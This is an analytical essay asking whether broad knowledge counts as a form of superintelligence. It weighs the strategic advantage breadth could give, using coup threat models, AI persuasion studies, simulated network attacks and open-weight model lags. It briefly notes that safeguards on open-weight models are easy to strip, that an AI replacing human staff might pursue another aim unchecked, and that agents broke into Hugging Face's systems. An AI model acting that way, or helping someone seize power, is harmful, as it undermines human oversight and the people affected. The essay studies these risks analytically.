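If mastering a field takes five years of study, mastering 285 fields takes 1,425 years. The reader sped up a thousandfold would finish in about 17 months of outside time. A thousandfold is also a modest speedup. *How smart could a superintelligence get?* argues that AIs could think 10,000 times faster than people, even if a transistor has to switch a thousand times for every signal a neuron fires. At that speed, the reader would finish in 52 days.

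Learning the long tail would take her longer. She would need 2,000 lifetimes of 70 years each to match the capacity of a trillion-parameter network if she kept learning at the usual human rate. Even at a thousand times normal speed, that is 140 years of outside time.

Her memory is a bigger problem. Suppose she masters one field every five years of her own time, or 0.2 fields a year, and loses 5% of her expertise each year. She will stop getting broader when she forgets as fast as she learns, at

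0.2 / 0.05 = 4 fields.

Speeding her up doesn't change this number, because she learns and forgets a thousand times faster. These rates are invented, and four may be too low because she could relearn old subjects quickly. But she would need a better memory as well as more speed to hold 285 fields at once.

She might not need to know them all, since she has the library. Checking the hospital's press statement against 30 fields would take an ordinary person 20 hours of searching, but it would take her 72 seconds. She could do this without broad knowledge if she knew which 30 fields to try and could understand what she found. Mastering toxicology first would take her about 44 hours, which is too long because the insurer wants its statement by noon.

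Speed can therefore replace a lot of breadth, and a fast enough machine could replace nearly all of it for knowledge found in a library. But the two are separate advantages at present, because nobody can speed up a person a thousandfold, and a language model that already knows toxicology can use it without thinking faster than a person.

### Does a university already have it?

A university can answer questions in hundreds of fields, so it has the breadth of a language model and usually more depth. But it is hard to get a fact from the professor who knows it to the one who needs it. Real organisations do this badly, as experiments on hidden profiles show. Suppose, though, that the imaginary university has no rivalry, secrecy or laziness.

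Its members still have to read. If 1,000 professors each write one page a day about what they have learned, and each reads everyone else's page at two minutes a page, the reading takes 33 hours a day. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* makes a related point about science. If each of *N* researchers writes *p* papers a year and reads *c*, then the share of the year's papers that any one of them reads is

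*c* / (*pN*).

Doubling the number of researchers halves this share. The field as a whole knows more, while each member knows a smaller part of it.

A coordinator could send each page only to the people who need it, but would need broad knowledge to do so. The university could also let its members read each other's thoughts instantly, or merge their minds, as Sotala imagines. Either change would start to turn the university into one broad mind, so it would no longer be evidence that a collective can do without one.

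The number of systems and their breadth of knowledge can also vary separately, as with the chess engine on many machines and the language model on one laptop. *Superintelligence 5* argues that a group's varied knowledge is not a special advantage of collectives, because a single fast system could take varied approaches at different times. If varied knowledge doesn't come from having many members, and the fast system must also get it from somewhere, then breadth seems to be a separate advantage.

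The same guide casts some doubt on whether collective superintelligence itself passes the second condition. A collective can only divide up the parts of a job that people can do in parallel. By Amdahl's law, which Sotala quotes, if a share *f* of the work can be divided among *n* workers, the job goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*).

If 90% of a task can be divided, 1,000 workers finish it about 9.9 times as fast as one worker, while a single mind that is 1,000 times faster finishes it 1,000 times as fast. In principle, a fast enough mind can do anything a collective can, and collectives deserve a separate category only because hiring people is much easier than speeding them up. A defender of breadth can fairly argue that breadth deserves one on similar practical grounds.

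### Is memory part of how good a mind is?

The superb reasoner who knows nothing might rediscover much of mathematics alone, but she could not work out the hospital's fire code or the year a museum opened, because she has nothing to infer them from. She would not even know that hospitals, oximeters or insurers exist. Quality can't replace breadth until she has something to read or observe, though she would probably learn very quickly after that.

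The system that recalls everything has the opposite problem, in that it can't tell which of its memories to trust. Klowden and Tao describe a small example from AI tools that search the literature. On a website of open problems, volunteers used the tools to report what was already known about each problem. The tools later treated those reports as authoritative, which made it harder for them to find anything the reports had missed. These tools were searching rather than recalling, but a system that judges evidence badly could make the same mistake with its own memories.

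So a mind can have breadth without good reasoning, or the reverse. Both could still belong to quality. Bostrom's quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people in practice can't, and no person can check a draft against 285 fields from memory. By that description, a broad enough mind might count as a quality superintelligence even if it reasons no better than we do.

The argument that breadth is just quality depends on the definition of intelligence, and Bostrom's book may not have a single one. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* finds three in it: the ability to do most of the cognitive tasks that people can do, a single measurable quantity somewhat like IQ, and skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. Breadth is plausibly part of intelligence in the first sense, since many of those tasks require knowledge. In the third sense, knowledge is something a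 mind uses rather than part of its intelligence.

The AI researcher François Chollet would not count breadth as a form of superintelligence. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it starts with and how much experience it gets. He sees skill as only the product of that process, and developers can give a system as much of it as they like with enough training data. We can infer that a person who plays chess well is intelligent, because she had to learn the game with a general ability, but we can't infer this about a chess program, because its programmers may have done the intelligent part.

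By the same reasoning, a language model's breadth is useful but is only weak evidence of intelligence on Chollet's definition. A woman who mastered 285 fields in 40 years would have learned about 36 times faster than someone who needs five years for each, and people would rightly call her a genius. A language model acquires its breadth from trillions of words. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need more than 300 lifetimes to read one trillion.

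Chollet's definition of intelligence is narrower than what most people mean by the word. A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of it. Chollet's definition also differs from Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which concerns how well a mind performs, not how much training it needed. A poisoned patient, for example, would rather have a doctor who learns slowly but knows the antidote than one who learns fast but doesn't know it yet. Chollet gives a good reason not to infer other abilities from breadth, but a weaker reason to leave breadth off a list of ways a mind can outperform us.

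### Hanson and Yudkowsky on what makes a mind powerful

Bostrom models quality superintelligence on people's advantage over other animals. If that advantage comes mostly from accumulated knowledge, then even quality superintelligence might consist largely of knowing more. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this on a blog in 2008 and in person in 2011, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects both exchanges. Their main question was whether one AI could improve itself so fast that it took over the world within weeks. Much of the answer depended on whether a mind gets its power from its *architecture*, meaning its overall design, or from its *content*, meaning the many particular facts, routines and strategies in it.

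Hanson thought content mattered far more. He argued that New York is powerful because it is full of people doing particular things, and that few of them would move to a better-planned city in the desert. He also pointed to Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that could modify itself but soon stopped improving. Lenat concluded that it had too little knowledge, and then built Cyc, an enormous database of facts that people entered by hand. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson predicted that future superintelligences would get their abilities mainly from "vast mental content and computational resources".

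Yudkowsky's best example was the chimpanzee, which has nearly the same brain areas as people but doesn't outperform us in any branch of science by having more relevant experience. He took this to show that a fairly small change in design can matter more than any amount of content. He guessed that AI needed about ten more deep insights. He thought a mind with the right design would have a "master trick" for learning, as people found in science, and could quickly absorb whatever it needed from the internet.

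Hanson replied that the crucial change in humans was language, which let them pass on what they learned and build on it. He said the rest of us would outcompete a group of people with better-designed brains who started from nothing in a forest, because we have so much more to build on. He thought chimps were absent from the economy partly because, like most animals, they won't take orders.

If Hanson is right, breadth could be more fundamental than Bostrom's list suggests, although content isn't the same as breadth. A violin maker can know an enormous amount, but only about violins. If Yudkowsky is right, a well-designed mind acquires breadth as it develops, so breadth hardly needs a separate category. Both agreed that a powerful AI would end up knowing a great deal, but they disagreed about whether this knowledge would be a cause of its power or a by-product.

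A later review, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, compares their predictions with what happened. Cyc was a clear failure for Hanson. It acquired about 25 million axioms, but language models do far more without them, so a large store of facts has little value if a system can't use it well. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at Go without studying any human games, which Yudkowsky took as evidence that accumulated human knowledge matters less than Hanson thought. Hanson replied that his view had always allowed narrow tools to improve quickly without much content. GPT-4, a far more general system, learned from a large fraction of what people have written, which fits Hanson's view better. The review calls this part of the dispute too unclear to award to either man, though one commenter would give it to Hanson because the leading systems mostly imitated experts and rarely produced new knowledge.

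That comment now looks wrong, since models produced new mathematics in 2026. Models became better at reasoning, which made such results possible, without a comparable increase in the number of facts stored at a given size. This supports Yudkowsky's view. But these models all learned first from a huge range of human text, and nobody has built a comparably general system without it. At least for now, broad content looks necessary for a general mind but not sufficient for a very good one.

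### The case for a fourth form

The best argument for adding breadth to the list is that a broad mind can notice connections that nobody would have thought to look for. A sped-up reader has to choose which book to read, and a university has to choose which professors to bring together. With the unit distance problem, nobody had a reason to assemble the right group of mathematicians. A mind that already knows both of the ideas to be connected doesn't need anyone to make that choice. This is the kind of effect the third condition requires.

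Its supporters can also argue that the usual objection holds breadth to an unfair standard. A system that recalls everything but reasons poorly is not a superintelligence, but neither is a mouse whose brain runs a thousand times faster, or a very large group of mice. Bostrom's speed superintelligence starts with a human-level mind and makes it faster. A breadth superintelligence should likewise start with a human-level mind and add the knowledge of hundreds of specialists. It would surpass every individual at many tasks, even if its reasoning and speed were ordinary.

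### The case against

But for Bostrom, a superintelligence has to *greatly exceed* human performance in virtually all domains. A mind as good as a toxicologist at toxicology and as good as a lawyer at law greatly exceeds each of them in the other's field, but it doesn't greatly exceed the best people in either field. Its only clear advantage over all of them together is on problems that cross fields, and models are still unreliable at noticing those connections unprompted. Even with perfect breadth, such a mind could be no better than a well-organised group of existing experts at most of what they do.

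Breadth also seems to have less indirect reach than Bostrom's three forms, because they could produce it more easily than it could produce them. The sped-up person could use her centuries of extra time to design better minds, and a superb reasoner with a library would soon acquire broad knowledge. A broad mind of ordinary speed and intelligence would have read all the papers on AI but would work through the remaining problems at one person's pace. If it were software, someone could run many copies to create a collective, but that advantage comes from being software, and a narrow program has it too.

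Counting storage as a fourth form would also leave no obvious place to stop. Someone could argue for reliability or easy editing in the same way, and Bostrom's three forms would grow into his list of ten advantages.

### Breadth as a multiplier

A position between these two treats breadth as a resource that makes the other three forms more productive. Suppose each job needs knowledge from *k* fields, chosen at random, and a mind knows a share *b* of all fields. Let *q* be the probability that it solves a job when it has the knowledge. Then the number of jobs it solves in a given time is proportional to

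speed × copies × *q* × *b*^*k*.

The superb reasoner who knows nothing has a *b* of zero and solves nothing. The system that recalls everything has a *b* of 1 but a very low *q*, so it solves little. If each job needs three fields, doubling *b* from 0.4 to 0.8 multiplies the output by eight, while doubling the speed only doubles it. Breadth helps most on problems that need many fields at once, and it helps a system more if that system is already fast, has many copies or reasons well.

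Real jobs don't draw on fields at random, and a mind can look up some of what it lacks, so the formula overstates how much missing knowledge reduces output. It also doesn't prove that breadth is only a resource, because speed and quality are multipliers in it too. The better reason to treat breadth differently is that it has a limit. A mind that has learned everything on record can broaden further only when somebody discovers or writes down something new. If a mind already knows 80% of fields, learning the rest would slightly less than double its output on three-field jobs. More speed or more copies could keep multiplying that output as long as there were jobs left to do.

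## How much strategic power would breadth confer?

Broad knowledge could in principle give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. An argument that it would has four premises:

1. Large undertakings, such as building an industry, fighting a war or seizing a government, need knowledge from many specialties.
2. One broad system can supply nearly all of that knowledge.
3. Whoever controls the system therefore needs fewer human collaborators, and can act faster and more secretly.
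4. Their rivals have no such system.

If all four were true, the system's owner would have a large advantage over everyone else, and perhaps a decisive one.

It takes many specialties to build or run something large, but often fewer to destroy it. An intruder who wants to shut down a hospital's computers has to know about computers, but hardly needs to know toxicology, fire engineering and insurance law. So breadth should help more with governing a country than with damaging part of one.

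One system can supply most of the knowledge that people have written down, but its mistakes add up. At Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy of about 92%, 30 independent answers will all be right

0.92³⁰ ≈ 8%

of the time. A company or a government would have its own specialists check the answers that matter most. A conspirator can't ask specialists without revealing the plan, so secrecy makes the model's mistakes harder to find. Comparing several models would catch some of them, but not the ones the models share.

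### Collaborators who can refuse

In their work on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) point out that people who seize power have always needed many others to help them. Officers, officials, engineers and lawyers can refuse, work slowly or warn somebody. If AI systems can do their jobs, a person seizing power no longer needs their consent.

Suppose a plan needs *n* collaborators, and each independently has a probability *p* of exposing it. It stays secret with probability

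(1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* is 5%, a plan that needs 30 people stays secret about 21% of the time, and one that needs three people stays secret about 86% of the time. A group of three can also start sooner, because finding 30 experts, winning their trust and briefing them takes time.

Davidson and his co-authors worry about three situations in particular. A head of state or of a company might staff an institution with AI systems that obey only them. Someone might build a hidden loyalty into systems that other people will later rely on. A small group might have sole access to the best models for hacking, planning or designing weapons. Breadth makes each situation more dangerous because a system that knows many trades could replace many kinds of people who might refuse to take part.

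The calculation probably exaggerates how much conspirators gain, because they can choose people they trust and hide the purpose of the work. An engineer who surveys a power station needn't know why anyone wants the survey. The people whose refusal stops a coup are also often needed for something other than their expertise. In August 1991, when Communist hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. A language model that could draft the hardliners' decrees would not have replaced that unit. Until machines can also do soldiers' work, a broad model would mainly replace advisers.

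The model may refuse as well. A company that runs a closed model, which customers can use only through its servers, can train it to decline such requests and can watch for people who make them. A conspirator who uses a closed model avoids 30 possible informers, but the company might notice. The company's own leaders face far fewer obstacles, which is one reason to worry about them. People who use open-weight models also face fewer obstacles, because such safeguards are often easy to remove once someone has the weights, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

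Someone who replaces people with AI also has to trust the AI. With no human staff left to check its work, they might not find out that it had made a serious error or was pursuing some other aim.

### Winning people over

A group that needs other people might try to persuade them. Broad knowledge should help with this, because a persuader needs facts about whatever subject comes up.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 British adults. They told each model to use one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the person's moral values. Supplying facts and evidence was the most effective strategy, moving opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Each additional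 checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average.

No campaigner has facts ready on 707 issues, but the models' advantage may come from producing claims quickly rather than from broad knowledge. The training and instructions that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, and a model that invents its evidence doesn't need to know the subject.

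A later set of experiments better separates the effects of speed and knowledge. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the ten issues and had about eight hours of paid time to research them. The models still moved opinions 6 points more than the debaters did. The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters, who could practise against the model that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place. This cut the gap to about 4 points.

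Next, the researchers limited the model to messages of about 50 words, sent after about 90 seconds, to match the debaters' messages. It made about 12 claims per conversation, down from 37, and did exactly as well as the coached debaters. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People could barely tell when a persuader had said false things.

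The model's lead over the debaters therefore came mostly from speed. At a human pace it matched people who had spent some 16 paid hours on those ten issues, and its breadth probably helped it do so. It could presumably have done about as well on an eleventh issue, for which the debaters would have had to start again, but this is a guess because the experiment didn't include one.

Models also beat professional fundraisers. People who could give away any part of a £1 bonus gave about 15 pence more to Save the Children after talking to a model than after talking to a canvasser who had worked for a firm that raised money for the charity. But the effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the political conversations, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was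 also no detectable effect on a new decision about donating four and a half months after the first.

The participants were also paid, and they typically spent 14 minutes in conversation. A computer could easily hold ten million such conversations, but someone would have to recruit ten million people.

Persuasive ability also seems to spread easily. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used a second model to choose the most persuasive of several replies written by Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop. This raised Llama's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, level with a much larger commercial model from 2024. If both sides of an election can have a persuasive model, neither gains much of a lead. The companies that supply the models might still gain, because they can decide which positions their models will argue for.

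### A simulated network attack

AISI tests models on a simulated 32-step attack against a corporate computer network. In spring 2026, it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in three of ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May, a newer version had finished it in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

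The attack draws on several branches of computer security, so a model needs some breadth to finish it. But earlier models also knew a great deal about computer security, and none of them finished. The newer models probably succeeded because they were better at working through a long task, which is depth. AISI cautions that when a model gets stuck, we can't tell from the record whether it lacked the security skill for that step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

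The result is also weak evidence that a model could replace a team. AISI estimates that one human expert could carry out the whole attack in about 20 hours, so a model that finishes it has done the work of one specialist. Someone with enough computing power could run thousands of copies at once, but that would be an advantage in coverage. The simulation was easier than a real attack on a well-protected company, because the model started with access to the network and nobody was defending the network.

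### Knowledge that firms and armies keep

Timothy B. Lee, who doubted that models could match scientists' hunches, raises a broader objection in Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*. He thinks people expect too much from AI because of chess, where a program can see the whole board and more computing power always helps. In most work, he argues, knowledge matters at least as much as computing power, and one piece of knowledge can't stand in for another, so knowing a lot about French literature won't help anyone design a rocket.

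This is true, but a broad model can know about both literature and rockets, so it doesn't need one kind of knowledge to stand in for another. Lee's other point is harder to answer. Rocket companies know things about rockets that they have never published, and armies and weapons makers know things about weapons that they won't share with anyone planning to overthrow them. Lee expects rocket companies to end up with the best AI for rockets and chip companies with the best AI for chips, so power stays spread out. On this view, a model trained on public text has broad knowledge only of what is public, which its owner's rivals can also get.

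Firms may not keep their knowledge private, though. They are already giving AI agents access to their email and laboratory records so that the agents can be useful. If many firms used the same supplier and let it train on what its agents saw, that supplier could acquire much of the knowledge Lee expects to stay divided among firms. Contracts and customers' caution make this less likely, but a supplier could break its contracts, and they wouldn't bind an intruder.

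Computing power can also sometimes create knowledge. A reader who replied to Lee's essay pointed to AlphaZero, which learned chess from scratch much as AlphaGo Zero had learned Go. This works where a program can practise easily and the results are reliable. Nobody has a simulator that reproduces war nearly as accurately as a program can reproduce chess.

Lee also suspected that models would level off near human performance once they had absorbed what people know, as a physics student gains little from her two-hundredth textbook. The mathematical results of 2026 go against this part of the 2023 essay. But weapons usually require secret data and factories, which mathematical proofs don't need.

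### The people and machines to carry out a plan

States and large companies already have breadth, because they employ specialists in every subject they need. Experiments on hidden profiles suggest that they use it imperfectly, and a model could help them combine what their staff know. A small group should gain much more. Suppose a state's experts cover 285 fields, five conspirators cover ten, and a model gives anyone who uses it a good command of 250. The conspirators would then cover at least 250 fields, while the state would still cover 285. They would still lack the state's laboratories, money and police.

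By contrast, a president who wants to overthrow a constitution already has the state's experts, buildings and weapons, but he can use them only if enough people obey him. A broad model would tell him little that his staff couldn't. He would want it because it would keep working for him when staff might resign.

Knowing how to do something is usually a small part of doing it. The Understanding AI essay gives the example of Thomas Edison, who tried 1,600 materials while looking for a good light bulb filament. If a new factory takes two years to research and design and three to build, a model that did the research and design instantly would still leave three years of construction. The model would also need many workers, and Lee expects people to be unwilling to help unless they know what the work is for.

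When Lee put this to Bostrom, Bostrom replied that a superintelligence might need less trial and error. It could search a huge number of designs for one that works even if some measurements are slightly off, much as Lego bricks click together without precise placing. Breadth might help, since a robust design may already exist in another industry. But the search would depend mostly on how well the system can predict what an untested design will do, which it can't look up. In the 2025 laboratory trial, beginners with models were no more likely to complete the core tasks than those without them.

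Physical work limits some undertakings much less than others. Attacks on computer networks and online persuasion campaigns take place entirely in software, so a group that owned nothing but computers could attempt either. Evidence from these two areas therefore matters more than their share of ordinary work would suggest.

### How long rivals stay behind

If everyone has a broad model, breadth raises everyone's ability but gives no one a lead. The premise that rivals have no such system may therefore be the most important of the four. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so the time open models take to catch up with closed ones is a useful measure of how long an exclusive ability lasts.

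The usual method is to take an open model's score and find how many months earlier a closed model reached it. The table combines findings from AISI, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It also includes an estimate by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, reported in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, and a newer estimate from the same site's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

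| Date | Source | What was compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Overall capability | 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Overall capability | 4 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | Overall capability of one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Computer security | 4–7 months |
| September 2026 | Mozilla | Length of software tasks | 4.4 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Computer security | 6–7 months |
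| November 2026 | Tom's Hardware | Chinese models, many of them open | Up to 9 months |

The estimates disagree partly because they use different tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared public and private tests and found that public tests understate the lag by almost a factor of two. Correcting for this could raise Epoch AI's estimate from four months to seven or eight. The lag may also be growing. According to Tom's Hardware, the United States has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips, and American developers have made it harder to train a new model on their models' answers.

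Open models seem to catch up in general knowledge sooner than in reasoning. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reported in July that Mozilla found open models at or near parity in general knowledge, while closed models still led in reasoning and complex autonomous tasks. If so, breadth is one of the worst abilities to base a lasting lead on. But Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese models fell slightly further behind when Artificial Analysis added tests such as Omniscience to its index. Open models may have caught up in recall sooner than in recognising what they don't know.

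Even a small gap in breadth could matter for a plan that needs many fields. In the earlier formula, output depends on *b*^*k*, where *b* is the share of fields a system knows and *k* is the number a job needs. If the leader knows 90% of fields and a rival knows 80%, the leader can complete about 1.4 times as many jobs that need three fields and about four times as many that need 12. But the rival can close much of this gap by consulting a few specialists, unless it is trying to keep its plan secret.

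For depth, a few months are worth more. AISI calculates from METR's data that the length of software tasks models can do has doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024. At that rate, a lag of *L* months means that the leader can handle tasks longer by a factor of

2^(*L*/4.2).

With Mozilla's lag of 4.4 months, the leader's model can do tasks about twice as long as a rival's can, and with a lag of nine months, about 4.4 times as long. When the leader's model can do a 20-hour task, a rival's could do one of about 10 hours with the shorter lag or about 4.5 hours with the longer one.

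These figures mostly compare released models. A company's staff can use a new model before anyone outside, as OpenAI did with the unreleased model that wrote its 722 manuscripts, so their lead over the public is longer than the table shows.

Being able to download a model also doesn't mean being able to run it. Kimi K3, one of the best open models of 2026, takes up about 1.5 terabytes, and Mozilla lists 64 or more specialised chips for running it as a service. The best open model that fits on a single chip scores 23 points lower than the leader on Artificial Analysis' index. A small group could pay a company to run Kimi K3, but that company might notice what the group was doing.

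### Do defenders get the same benefit?

Rivals with the same model may not be equally safe. Kimi K3 is far behind the leading American models at attacking computer systems, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, but its safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks. It completed AISI's 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, only a few months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so.

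AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. The benefit depends on how fast defenders act. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that an open model had used published security fixes for Firefox, which reveal the weaknesses they repair, to create working attacks before users received the updates.

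The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* gives both sides of this dispute. Hugging Face used an open model to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that defences which stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic, Papadatos, replies that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a criminal gang can. The administrator would probably agree with him, since she may have equipment that nobody can update without interrupting patients' care.

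### Domination, a temporary lead and small groups

A decisive strategic advantage is the outcome with the least support. By early 2023, the best language models already had "more general knowledge than any living person" (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*). OpenAI had the strongest of them for months, and it gained customers but no decisive advantage. This is a weak test, because OpenAI wasn't trying to dominate anyone and GPT-4 reasoned badly. But if breadth alone were enough, we would expect to have seen some sign of it by now.

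MacAskill and Moorhouse take the possibility of takeover seriously, but mainly for reasons other than breadth. They estimate that the total amount of thinking done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as the amount done by people, and they think this could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. At that pace, a nine-month lead would equal seven and a half years of ordinary progress. Such a lead might be decisive, and a broad system could use it in every field at once. They expect slow experiments and human institutions to hold back some fields much more than others. The experiments on persuasion and computer security don't show whether this acceleration will happen.

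There is better evidence for a large advantage that rivals can contest. A campaign with a persuasive model can move opinions further than its opponents' best speakers, at least for a while, and has time to do so if rivals lag by four to nine months. How much this matters depends on how long the contest lasts. A company that leads its industry for six months can earn a lot of money before its competitors catch up. But an election happens on one day and a coup can be over in three, so the losers may get a comparable model too late to use it.

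The evidence is most relevant to small groups, which have the least breadth of their own. Beginners with models answered several times as many biology questions correctly as beginners with only the internet, a model small enough to run on a laptop persuaded people about as well as a commercial one, and a model that anyone can download finished the simulated attack. These results show greater ability on written or computer-based tasks, though some of it came from reasoning or speed rather than breadth. They don't show how often small groups would cause serious harm, which also requires equipment, practical skill and a motive.

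Measures against one of these dangers can make another worse. MacAskill and Moorhouse want many parties, in several democratic countries, to keep access to the most capable AI, so that no one can monopolise it. Open weights would also give access to small groups that want to do harm, and AISI points out that a developer can't recall a model once people have copied it. Competing companies could provide access to closed models and still watch for misuse, but everyone would then depend on those companies, whose leaders are among the people Davidson and his co-authors worry about.
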